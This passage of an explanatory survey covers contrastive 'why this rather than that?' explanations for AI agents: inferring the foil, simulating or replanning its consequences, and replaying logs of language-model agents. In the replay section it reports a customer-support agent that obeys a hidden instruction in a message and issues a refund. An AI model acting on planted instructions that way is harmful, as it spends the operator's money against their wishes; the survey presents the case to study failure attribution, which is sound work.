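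One group of about 50 people chose what the asker meant from three options. The other three groups read the same stories but answered different questions:

- what could happen next (before learning what Sally did)
- which alternative was closest to what happened
- what could have happened instead

The answers to the last question best predicted the foils that the first group chose, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people work out the foil from what would seem surprising once they know the outcome. A reader of Sally's story may at first expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, they can guess that she wanted cooler air too, or wanted to help Frank. The air conditioning would have worked better, so it becomes the obvious alternative.

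This evidence is limited because "what could have happened instead?" is almost the same question as "what was the foil?", so it isn't very surprising that the answers agree. The participants also chose from prepared lists and couldn't hear which word the asker stressed, though stress can reveal the foil in speech.

Similarly, before the robot moves at the junction, an onlooker might expect it to go Left because that is quicker. Once it goes Right, they may conclude that it is avoiding the crowd, which it could also do by waiting for the crowd to thin out.

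Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the stories to four language models, sampling 50 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice of foil matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Guessing would match in about 5. The models' answers about what could have happened instead also did not reliably predict the foils they chose. The researchers suggest that people asking a chatbot "why?" may need to state the foil. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer with a single letter, so newer models that can reason first might do better.

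A program can also use "not P" as the foil, which avoids having to infer a specific one. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) interprets "why did the vehicle drive down road A?" as asking why it didn't take a different route. It then considers what would have happened if the vehicle had not taken road A. If the other route would have taken longer, the explanation is that road A saved time. This works well when there is only one other route, or when all the others are worse for the same reason. But if a program ruled out Right and let the corridor robot choose again, the robot would go Left. The explanation would then compare Right with Left, even though the onlooker was thinking of Wait.

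### Guessing from context

Where an agent follows if-then rules, the foil can come from what the program knows about the rules and the user. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* describes a plugin for home automation that looks for the rule the user expected to take effect. It distinguishes three confusing situations: the system did something else, it did nothing, or an error occurred. After an error, the plugin assumes that the user expected the last rule that fired before it. In the other two situations, it scores the rules on up to four factors:

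- how similar a rule's conditions are to those of the rule that fired (if one did)
- whether the user created the rule
- how often the rule has fired over some period
- how often the system has explained the rule before

The similarity of two rules is the number of conditions they share divided by the number of different conditions they have between them. A standard ranking method called TOPSIS then combines the factors. It puts them on a common scale and measures how far each rule is from an imaginary rule with the best score on every factor (*d*ᵦ) and from one with the worst score on every factor (*d*𝓌). The plugin picks the rule with the highest value of

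$$\frac{d_w}{d_w+d_b}$$

where *d_b* and *d_w* are those two distances.

Suppose the air conditioning came on because the room was above 25 °C, someone was in it and it was summer. A second rule turns on a fan if the room is above 25 °C, someone is in it and the window is open. A third, which the user wrote, closes the blinds if the room is above 25 °C and the sun is shining in. The fan rule has a similarity of 0.5 to the rule that fired because they share two of four conditions, and the blinds rule shares one, for a similarity of 0.25. If the fan rule has fired three times and the blinds rule four times, and the system has explained each once, the fan rule scores 0.30 and the blinds rule 0.70. The plugin would select closing the blinds as the action the user expected, mainly because the user wrote that rule.

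Its template would then produce an explanation like "The air conditioning came on instead of the blinds closing because the room was above 25 °C, someone was in it and it was summer." The explanation names a foil but doesn't use it to filter the reasons. It includes the heat, which is a condition of both rules, and leaves out the lack of sun, which is why the blinds stayed open.

The four factors are plausible guesses about what people expect. The paper presents its four test scenarios as showing that the approach is feasible, so how often real users expect the rule the plugin picks is still unknown. The plugin also can't choose an action that no rule covers, such as opening a window in a building with no rule for it.

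### Using the agent's own ranking

An agent that acts on action values already ranks its options, so a program can pick a foil without knowing anything about the user. One choice is the second-best foil, the action with the second-highest value. For the corridor robot this is Left, at 4.5, so the onlooker who was thinking of Wait gets an answer about the crowd. The program could instead pick the action with the lowest value, which here is Wait, at 2.5. But if the robot could also abandon the delivery, that action might have an even lower value and would then become the foil.

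The program can also choose the alternative nearest to the action the agent took, but which one is nearest depends on how the program measures distance. Left is nearest to Right in action value, while Wait is arguably nearer in terms of the trip itself. Both alternatives differ from Right by 20 seconds, but the agent passes the same number of people with Wait as with Right, and six more with Left.

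Buçinca and colleagues describe similar rules for classifiers, where the foil is commonly the closest alternative that would change the model's decision. They object that what is close for the model may not match how people think about the task.

Using the agent's second-best action as the foil assumes that the person ranks the actions much as the agent does. But someone who ranked them exactly as the robot did would have expected it to go Right and had little reason to ask. People often ask because they rank the actions differently, so the agent's second choice may not be their first.

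The rule also works badly when actions are continuous. If a car turns its wheels by 10 degrees, the second-best action may be to turn them by 10.01 degrees, and few people would ask why it didn't do that. A second-best foil is more useful to a developer who wants to know which alternative the agent came closest to choosing.

### Keeping every valid foil

Winikoff's method for agents that follow explicit plans avoids guessing. If a question leaves the foil out, the program works out the contrastive explanation for every valid foil and merges them:

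$$E(X/?)=\bigcup_{f\,\in\,\mathrm{vf}(X)}E(X/f)$$

Here *X* is the agent's action, vf(*X*) is the set of valid foils, and *E*(*X*/*f*) is the set of reasons for doing *X* rather than *f*. The merged answer leaves out a reason only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil.

A valid foil is an action that the agent didn't take but could have taken in place of *X*. Testing this directly would require a search through the different ways the agent could have acted, so Winikoff uses the structure of the agent's plans instead. The plans form a tree, and the agent has to carry out all the branches at some points and pick one at others. An action is a valid foil for *X* if, at some point where the agent picks one branch, *X* is a possible first action in the branch it picked and that action is a possible first action in another.

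In the coffee example, where the agent took its own staff card, the three valid foils are taking a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not valid, because the agent would have to go there first. A foil can be valid even if it would have failed. Ann was out, but going to her office is still a valid foil, and her absence helps explain why the agent didn't go.

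Merging can bring back reasons that a single foil would leave out. If the foil is a colleague's card, the explanation contains two of the original six reasons. But under Winikoff's rules, the explanation for not going to Ann's office contains all six, because the choice between kitchen, office and shop is at the top of the tree and every later choice bears on how the agent came to take its own card. The merged answer is therefore the same as the full explanation. Merging would help more if the agent picked up a card only after walking to the kitchen, because it would already have decided where to get coffee and the only valid foil would be a colleague's card.

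For the corridor robot, Left and Wait are both valid foils, so a merged answer would mention the crowd, the time and the risk of a refused delivery. The onlooker would get the reasons for not waiting, plus an irrelevant one. Each reason would also need to be matched to a foil, since Right is slower than Left but faster than Wait.

### Predicting what a person would have chosen

If people ask "why?" when an agent doesn't do what they expected, a model of what people expect could supply the foil. Buçinca and colleagues built a program of this kind that gives advice and explains it. It has four modules:

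1. A task model makes the recommendation, which is the fact.
2. A human model predicts what an average person would choose, which is the foil.
3. A contrast module finds the ways in which the two differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4, writes up the differences and adds any common knowledge the reader needs to follow them.

The task is to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. Natalie, for example, is a retired 62-year-old who isn't very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The program recommends pilates and predicts that many people would choose resistance training. It therefore explains that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates is better for flexibility. A full explanation for pilates also covers its intensity and the fact that people usually do it indoors and in groups.

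To score an exercise, the program rates how well it fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences and adds up the ratings using a set of weights. The researchers estimated one set of weights from the choices of an exercise expert and another from those of online workers without special training. The foil is the exercise that scores highest with the second set of weights, apart from the one the program recommends. The contrast module then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights:

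$$\Delta = w_e\circ g(x,y_{\text{fact}})-w_e\circ g(x,y_{\text{foil}})$$

Here *x* is the character, *y* is an exercise, *g* lists how well they fit in each respect, *wₑ* is the list of expert weights, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Positive entries of Δ favour the fact and negative ones favour the foil. This is the same kind of subtraction used to compare Right with Left in time and bumps. The human model only determines which alternative to subtract.

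To test the program, the researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 questions under one of five conditions, then another five alone. The researchers measured learning by the score on the last five questions, adjusted for the score on the first five. They simulated the task model to control its mistakes, and it was wrong on four of the 14 questions.

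The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

| Condition | Score after the help ended | Effect size compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Full explanation | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57), not significant after correction |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
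| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) |

In the fourth condition, participants answered each question before seeing the recommendation, and the program used their answer as the foil. If they had chosen the recommended exercise, the program gave them a full explanation.

Participants learned more with predicted foils than with full explanations, with an effect size of 0.35 (0.11 to 0.60, *p* = 0.02). The difference between 47% and 39% is less than half a question out of five. Predicted foils had a smaller advantage over random ones, 0.26 (0.02 to 0.50), which was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.09). Predicted foils and participants' own answers did not differ significantly (0.18, −0.07 to 0.43).

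The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a contrast can teach more than a full explanation than that the foil must be a good prediction. But the experiment made it easy for random foils to do well. Every exercise on the list met some of a character's needs, so even a random one was usually worth considering, and about one in six random foils would have matched the predicted foil by chance. The researchers also used one human model for everybody, although people's choices varied widely. They think a model fitted to each person might do better.

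The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but only in the conditions with AI help. This may have exaggerated the benefit of help compared with no AI, but it shouldn't have favoured one type of explanation over another.

While people had AI help, contrasts didn't make them more accurate than full explanations did. Participants chose the right exercise 56% of the time with predicted foils, 57% with their own answers as foils and 58% with full explanations, compared with 31% for people with no AI. Neither kind of contrast differed significantly from full explanations (effect sizes of −0.15 and −0.08). When the recommendation was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either predicted foils or full explanations. The foil was also wrong in those cases, so comparing the two exercises couldn't lead anyone to the right one.

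The type of help also affected how people felt about the task. Predicted foils gave them a greater sense of autonomy than full explanations, but no greater sense of competence or of connection to the AI. People who had to answer first gave lower ratings on all three than people who saw predicted foils. This is a reason to predict the foil even when the system could ask, although using a person's own answer guarantees the right foil. Ratings for random and predicted foils were similar. For these ratings, the paper reports overall tests across the conditions (*F* = 6.40 for competence, 8.85 for autonomy and 9.02 for connection to the AI, all significant), not effect sizes for each pair.

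All of this concerns decision support, where each piece of advice stands alone, and not an agent whose actions affect the situations it faces next. The participants also learned about exercise, and the experiment didn't test whether they could predict what the program would recommend.

A similar model for the corridor robot would need data on what people would do at junctions like this one. If most would wait, the program would pick Wait as the alternative and answer the onlooker's question, but it would give the wrong contrast to anyone who had expected the robot to go Left.

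### One action, a sequence, a policy or a habit

Whoever chooses the foil also has to decide its scale. The onlooker might have in mind a single action, a sequence such as waiting and then going Left, or a policy such as always taking the shortest route. The shortest-route policy matches the robot's own at any junction where the shortest route is also the best one, so only the other junctions help to explain the difference between the two policies.

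*TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain reinforcement learning agents, allows three kinds of foil. The first changes the agent's action at a given time and can keep the change in place over an interval. The second starts from a description of how the agent might have behaved and adjusts how smooth the agent's sequence of actions is. The third replaces the agent's policy with a fundamentally different strategy.

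A recurring behaviour is broader than one sequence of actions and narrower than a policy. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of queries. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so its frequency needs explaining rather than any single choice. Rachum and colleagues reviewed how three surveys had classified explanation methods for reinforcement learning and found 105 papers about single actions, 11 about sequences and 192 about policies. None of the methods let a user specify a behaviour and get an explanation of it.

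To make this possible, they define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy:

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

Here Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For a self-driving car, a measure of tailgating could be the average probability that the car does not slow down when it is close to the vehicle ahead. Such a measure depends only on the probabilities of the agent's actions, not on what happens afterwards. The corridor robot's behaviours could therefore include "goes Left when the left corridor is busy" but not "bumps into people".

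A behaviour measure can be contrastive in two ways. In these formulas, π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it observes *o*:

$$\text{Two actions:}\quad m(\pi)=\pi(a_P\mid o)-\pi(a_Q\mid o)$$

$$\text{Two observations:}\quad m(\pi)=\pi(a\mid o_P)-\pi(a\mid o_Q)$$

The first measure corresponds to "why Right rather than Left?" and the second to "why Right today but not yesterday?" If a less consistent robot chose Right 70% of the time at this junction, Left 20% and Wait 10%, the first measure would be 0.5 with Left as the foil and 0.6 with Wait. The corridor robot always chooses Right here, so its first measure is 1 with either foil.

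"Why Right rather than Left?" then becomes "why is *m* high?" That isn't an answer, but it gives a program a number to work with. If the measure is differentiable, the program can calculate how small changes to the policy would affect it. Rachum and colleagues propose this formulation without implementing an explanation method. They describe how three existing methods could be adapted to explain a behaviour, by finding:

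- which training experiences made it stronger or weaker
- how much each feature of the agent's observations contributes to it
- the smallest change to the policy that would bring it to a chosen level

They also provide a driving simulator for testing such methods. As an example, they define a collision behaviour using six situations in which the car's action led to a crash two steps later, and track its strength during training.

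Someone still has to choose the observations that define a behaviour, which can be difficult. One policy might change lanes to overtake when the car ahead is 20 metres away, and another when it is 10 metres away. Most people would say both overtake, but a measure based only on what the agent does at 20 metres could give the second policy a misleadingly low score.

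## What would have happened if the agent had done the other thing?

To compare the outcomes of the agent's action and a chosen foil, a program needs to work out what would have followed from the foil. Because the foil never happened, the program has to simulate, predict or plan its consequences. It must also specify how the agent behaves after the foil, and different choices can lead to very different answers.

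### Forcing one action

The simplest method is to force a single action, as Amitai and colleagues do with their simulated car. Their program, COViz, runs the agent in a simulator and repeats three steps at every state:

1. Find the action the agent prefers and the foil, which by default is the second-best action.
2. Make the agent take the foil, let it follow its policy after that, and record the next *k* states.
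3. Return the simulator to the original state and let the agent carry on with the action it prefers.

The program then pairs each foil run with what the agent did from the same state. On screen, a red rectangle marks where the car would have been, moving away from the real car as the runs diverge. If *k* is too small, the foil's consequences may not have appeared yet. If *k* is too large, much of what viewers see comes from later states rather than the choice in question.

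An agent passes through far too many states for anyone to watch every pair, so COViz can also rank them by importance:

$$\mathrm{Im}(s_i)=\left|V(s^{P}_{i+k})-V(s^{Q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state *s* onwards. The two states are those the agent reaches *k* steps after taking the fact action, *P*, and the foil action, *Q*. In the user studies, people saw the four highest-ranked pairs for each agent.

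This score can be distorted because it leaves out any reward the agent collects during the *k* steps. Suppose the runs for the corridor robot last 20 seconds. If the robot goes Left, it has delivered the parcel by then and has no more reward to collect, so its state is worth 0. If it goes Right, it has yet to deliver the parcel and its state is worth about 8. The score is therefore about 8, although Right is better than Left by only 1. If the runs last 40 seconds, the robot has delivered the parcel either way and the score is 0. Adding the rewards collected during the run would correct both results. The problem matters less on the simulated highway, which has no destination to reach early.

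### When the agent undoes the foil

Amitai and colleagues also tried selecting states where the agent's action values differed most. In those states the agent had a strong incentive to return the car to its original path after the forced action, and the two runs looked almost identical. They note that this depends on the task, since some deviations are easy to reverse and others are impossible.

The corridor robot would have the same problem if it could choose again every second. After one forced second in the left corridor, it would turn back, because turning back would be worth 5.4 (41 more seconds and one person) and carrying on would be worth 4.6 (19 more seconds and seven people). The comparison would then show that "going Left" makes the robot arrive two seconds later, with no extra risk of a bump. That correctly describes taking one step to the left, but the person wanted to know about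 taking the left corridor all the way.

Forcing a longer sequence of actions solves this. After five seconds, the robot would no longer turn back if it hasn't passed anyone yet. Amitai and colleagues suggest forced sequences as future work, and *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) already allows them. The user can propose a single action, part of a route, or a whole route, and the agent completes the rest.

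A program can also search for the alternative sequence. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare an agent's sequence with an alternative, and three of them find the alternative with an evolutionary algorithm or dynamic programming. One approach, on which *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* is modeled, looks for a sequence that leads to a better outcome and changes at most *k* actions. This is useful for finding mistakes, but the search may return an alternative that nobody had in mind.

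### Comparing two agents

COViz developed from DISAGREEMENTS, a method for comparing two agents that Amitai and Amir (2021) presented in *I Don't Think So*. One agent leads, and at each state the program checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the second agent follows its own policy for a few steps (five in the video game Frogger, ten on the highway) before the program brings it back to the leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations they encounter.

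The other agent's action serves as the foil, so no one has to choose one. That agent's own policy favors the deviation, so it is less likely to turn straight back. The two agents' paths may still converge soon, for example after they pass the same car on different sides, so DISAGREEMENTS ranks the points where the paths diverge by how much the end states differ.

Two agents may score states on different scales, so the program rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the two agents' values for each end state, and the score is the difference between the totals. If they rate the leader's end state 0.9 and 0.8 and the other's 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. But if each rates its own end state 0.9 and the other's 0.2, both totals are 1.1 and the score is 0. The score is therefore higher when both agents agree that one of them ended up worse off, and it can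 miss a conflict of priorities, such as one between a cautious driver and a fast one. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same splitting procedure to study such conflicts.

### Turning the question into a policy

Some questions describe a rule and not a fixed list of actions. "Why don't you go right until you hit a wall, and then up?" applies to many states, and the number of steps to the wall may vary. The method of van der Waa and colleagues turns such a question into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

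$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

*Q_t* contains the values the agent learned, *Q_I* the bonuses for the actions in the question, and *Q_f* the values for the foil policy. The agent then chooses from *Q_f* in its usual way. The corridor robot would go Left only if the bonus for Left were more than 1, because Left is worth 4.5 and Right 5.5.

The program learns *Q_I* by simulating states near the current one and giving the foil action an extra reward:

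$$R_I(s_i,a_f)=\frac{\lambda_f}{\lambda}\,w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f)-R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon),\qquad w(s_i,s_t)=e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

Here *s_t* is the current state, *s_i* is a simulated one and *d* is the distance between them. The foil action is *a_f*, the agent's own action is *a_t*, and *R* is the ordinary reward. The agent's discount factor is λ (γ in the first section), and λ_f is a separate discount factor for the foil. The designers can adjust three things:

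- **σ** sets how far the user's request reaches. The weight *w* is 1 at the current state, 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. The simulation should run for at least 3σ steps, by which point the agent is back on its own policy.
- **ε** sets how strongly the agent prefers the foil action to its own.
- **λ_f** sets how short-sighted the foil policy is. At 0, the agent takes the foil action whenever it is close enough to the current state. Near 1, it may do something else first if that gives it more chances to take the foil action later.

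The reward formula doesn't quite match this description. If each of the corridor robot's trips counts as one step, the term in square brackets is 4.5 − 5.5 = −1, so Left would get a penalty and become even less attractive. With the two rewards swapped and λ_f equal to λ, the bonus is 1 + ε and Left is worth 5.5 + ε, just above Right, which is presumably the intention. Setting λ_f to 0 would also remove the bonus instead of forcing the foil. In longer tasks, the bonus may be too small, because it is based on the gap between the immediate rewards, which may be smaller than the gap between action values that it has to cover.

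The idea of a foil policy doesn't depend on this formula. A foil policy's advantage over forcing is that the agent can depart from the user's exact words when that yields more reward, so the simulation shows how the agent would act if it had the user's preference. But the agent may then do something the user didn't ask about.

### From two runs to an explanation

In van der Waa and colleagues' main example, an agent starts at the bottom left of a grid and must reach the top right. Entering the forest carries a small penalty, while falling into a trap or standing next to a monster ends the run. The monster approaches once the agent enters its part of the grid. The agent goes up first, and the user asks the question about the wall. The foil policy therefore gets a bonus for going right, and for going up when there is a wall on the right.

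The program simulates both policies and takes the most likely next state at each step. Because the states are mostly coordinates, which mean little to users, it translates them with classifiers that recognise concepts such as being next to a wall or a trap. It also predicts outcomes, such as reaching the goal or entering the forest, and the designers can mark each as good or bad. Each run becomes a set of concepts and outcomes, and the program compares the sets in one of two ways:

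$$\text{one-sided: } \mathrm{Path}(\pi_t)\setminus \mathrm{Path}(\pi_f)\qquad\quad \text{symmetric: } \mathrm{Path}(\pi_t)\,\triangle\,\mathrm{Path}(\pi_f)$$

The one-sided difference includes only what happens under the agent's policy, π_t, and not under the foil policy, π_f. The symmetric difference also includes what happens only under π_f. Suppose both routes go through the forest, but the agent's route reaches the goal and the user's ends next to the monster. Both differences leave out the forest because the routes share it. The one-sided answer is "I reach the goal", and the symmetric answer adds "and your route ends next to the monster".

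The symmetric difference is usually the safer choice, because an agent often rejects a foil because of something bad that only the foil would bring. If the concepts for the corridor robot were "long trip" and "crowd", the one-sided answer to "why not Left?" would be "long trip", which is true but is a reason against going Right. Sets also don't record amounts. If the concept were "passes people" instead of "crowd", it would apply to both corridors, so either kind of difference would leave out the main reason.

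### Looking beyond the most likely path

The most likely trip down the left corridor has no bumps, so a program that follows only the most likely path would report that Left is faster and has no disadvantages. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make this criticism of van der Waa and colleagues' method, and replace the single path with an average for each future step:

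$$O_h(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,o_h\;\middle|\;\text{take } a \text{ now, then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

Here *o_h* measures an outcome *h* steps after action *a*. If *o_h* is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of the event at that step. If *o_h* is the reward, discounting the expected values and adding them up gives the ordinary action value. A contrastive explanation compares the expected values for the fact with those for the foil, step by step.

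Ruggeri and colleagues tested this with a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, and a failed move still uses fuel. In one state the taxi goes south, and the foil is going east. If it goes south, it will most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it has roughly a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it refuels first and takes much longer. The risk of running out is similar either way, so the taxi goes south to avoid the extra driving and refuelling. Comparing the two action values would have shown only that south was better.

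The predictions come from models trained after the policy, on data from an agent that explores, because the policy itself may never take the foil action. The average squared errors were below 0.001, but the worst errors were large and usually involved foil actions. For the probability of dropping off the passenger, the largest error averaged 0.44 for actions the policy rejected and 0.12 for those it chose. The largest errors were also higher for rejected actions in four of the other five events. Such explanations can therefore be much less reliable about the alternative than about what the agent did.

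### Planning again with the foil

Planning programs can go further and search for the best way to continue once the foil is in place. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) does this for seven types of question, based on 168 questions that 15 people asked about three planning scenarios. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all.

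Like the planning tools described earlier, the method treats the foil as an extra requirement and writes it into the problem before an ordinary planner solves it. To require an action, the method adds a fact that only this action can make true and includes that fact in the goal. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start and that the action would make false, then requires that fact to be true at the end.

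In the running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, must move two pallets between six shelves. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets, which takes 20.0 units of time.

| Question | Result of planning again with the foil |
|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load the second pallet? | Tom delivers it, and the plan takes 23.5 units |
| Why does Tom go from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | If Tom stays, it blocks Jerry, and the plan takes 23.5 units |
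| Why does Tom prepare shelf 6 instead of loading the pallet there? | There is no plan that reaches the goal |

The new plan shows that Tom moves to shelf 2 to get out of the way, which isn't obvious because its work is finished by then. For the last question, the program keeps the original plan up to the point in question, makes Tom load the pallet and plans the rest. Both robots are then holding pallets, and no shelf is ready. They are stuck because a robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet.

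A planner can also include the foil in a plan without using its effects. When a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner adds that action but never uses the shelf. The resulting plan takes 23.0 units, but it doesn't show what the user might have hoped to gain. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version in which the action must contribute to the goal. The plan then takes 29.0 units, and Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. Preparing the shelf is technically necessary for the later steps, but the whole detour is still redundant.

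The answers also depend on the planner. If it doesn't always find the best plan, it may make the foil look worse than it is, and failing to find any plan doesn't always prove that none exists. The user can add more constraints and try again, which may produce a better alternative.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* applies a similar idea to an agent that schedules nurses. The agent incurs penalties for breaking rules, such as 7 points for assigning one nurse to a night shift that needs three, or 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference. When a user questions a decision, the program checks the alternative schedule for penalties. Each penalty is already attached to a rule, so the program doesn't need the classifiers that van der Waa and colleagues need to describe what would have gone wrong.

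### What did the agent expect?

A rollout shows what would happen if the agent acted now, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Suppose the corridor robot trained in a building where passing each person carried a 10% chance of a bump, rather than the 5% in its current building. It would have learned that Right is worth 5 and Left is worth 1. Rollouts in the current building would show Right ahead by only 1, not 4, with half as many bumps as the robot had learned to expect. The consequences shown would be correct, but they would not match the learned values that led the robot to choose Right.

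*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) gives several reasons for such mismatches, including randomness, differences between training and use, and biases in the learning method. One blackjack agent in the paper learned from a small, fixed set of past games and came to overestimate its chances of going bust, so it was too quick to stop taking cards. Simulating new games with a fair deck wouldn't reveal that belief.

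They argue that nobody can, in general, recover an agent's expectations from its action values afterwards. An action value is a single total, and many different futures can add up to the same total. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms, each offering a choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, with no discounting. Both rooms are therefore worth 2, and that number doesn't show which room the agent expects to enter or where the reward will come from.

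The example supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem drawn from it, which rules out any after-the-fact explanation whenever there are several optimal policies. Someone who had all the action values and a map of the rooms could still work out what the agent would do after entering either room. They couldn't recover the experience that produced the values, which is a serious gap when explaining what the agent expected but a smaller one when predicting what it will do.

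Yau and colleagues' solution is to record expectations during training. Alongside each action value, the program keeps a "belief map", *H*(*s*,*a*), of how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. After every step it updates the map in the same way as the action value:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^{*})-H(s,a)\right)$$

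Here **1**ₛ,ₐ counts the current visit, *s′* is the next state, *a*\* is the action with the highest value there, and α is the learning rate. If the maps and action values both start at zero, they stay consistent throughout training, so multiplying each expected number of visits by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the action value. For the robot from the more dangerous building, a similar record for Left would contain one delivery, 20 seconds and 0.7 bumps, giving an action value of 10 − 2 − 7 = 1.

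Subtracting the map for the action the agent rejected from the map for the action it chose shows how the two differ. For a simulated taxi, Yau and colleagues found one state where going east was worth 7.7 and going south 7.1, and the maps showed two distinct routes of similar quality. In another state, the agent expected the second-best action to leave the taxi stuck where it was.

The maps grow quickly because each state-action pair needs an entry for every other pair. A neural network can approximate them, but it starts from random numbers, so consistency is no longer guaranteed.

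Alabdulkarim and colleagues also train extra models alongside the agent, one for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The program uses these "influence predictors" to explain that the user's route goes too near the stairs. Each predictor's output is calculated as if all later actions brought the agent as much of that type of reward or penalty as possible, rather than from what the agent expects to happen. The output for stairs is therefore based on an agent that heads for them, which makes it closer to a measure of how easily the agent could fall than of how likely it is to fall.

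### Replaying language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually has no action values to compare, but it can leave a log of its messages, tool calls and results. Researchers have begun to rerun such agents from a chosen point in the log with one step changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

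Shah's program restores the information the agent had at a given step, changes something and runs the agent forward many times. It can force an action, which corresponds to choosing a foil. It can also replace a tool's result, edit the history, switch to another model or let the agent choose again. The last option is Shah's main way of finding the step that caused a failure, but it doesn't test any particular foil. It also fails for an agent that always makes the same choice. The corridor robot would go Right every time, so choosing again would have no effect, however much the choice mattered.

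Related methods change other parts of the run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes CausalFlow and C3. CausalFlow replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether a failure becomes a success, while C3 tries different messages from one agent in a team. *MACIE* (2025) replaces all of one agent's actions and uses a learned model to predict how the others would respond. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten search results, reruns a search agent from that point, and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That attribution is justified only if rerunning the agent without the change would reproduce the original run.

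### The same luck or new luck

Rerunning an agent from a given step normally means making all its later random choices again, which can make an irrelevant step look important. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with a four-step process. The first three steps each pick 0 or 1 at random, but only the second, a retrieval, affects the outcome. The fourth, a tool call, copies the retrieval 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome when each step's value is picked again.

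| Step | New random choices afterwards | Same random choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If each rerun makes new random choices, the first step appears to matter as much as the retrieval, because rerunning the first step also reruns the retrieval. Shah deals with this by blaming the latest step that still has a detectable effect. Mahale keeps the original random choices for the later steps, which reduces the measured effect of the irrelevant steps to exactly zero.

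A result of zero still doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, changing the retrieval changes the tool call in the opposite direction. The retrieval then affects the outcome in two ways that cancel out, so the outcome stays at 0.5.

The same issue arises in any simulation with hidden influences. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a counterfactual rollout should replay the same world and change only the decision. For the corridor robot, a program would need to know whether each person on the left would have stepped aside on that trip. The record of a trip to the right doesn't contain that information, so the program would have to infer it or average over the possibilities.

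Keeping the luck fixed is the right way to work out what caused a particular result. But when the robot chose, it didn't know who would step aside, so an average over many possible trips is a better guide to why it went Right. If all seven people would have moved, Left would have been the better choice on that trip, but the robot's reason for avoiding it would be just as sound.

Keeping the randomness fixed also requires recording more than the agent's actions. Mahale argues that logs should include the random draws behind each choice. Even then, as Shah points out, models that run on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input. The demonstrations also replace real tools with reproducible imitations, whereas rerunning a real refund would pay the customer twice.

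## Which expected gains and losses decided the choice?

A simulated run of the foil shows what would have happened, but the viewer still has to guess how much each event mattered to the agent. An agent that acts on its action values has already weighed those events, so a program can compare the two actions' values instead. However, each action value is a single total. If an agent in a racing game swerves, its action values show that it preferred to swerve, but not whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

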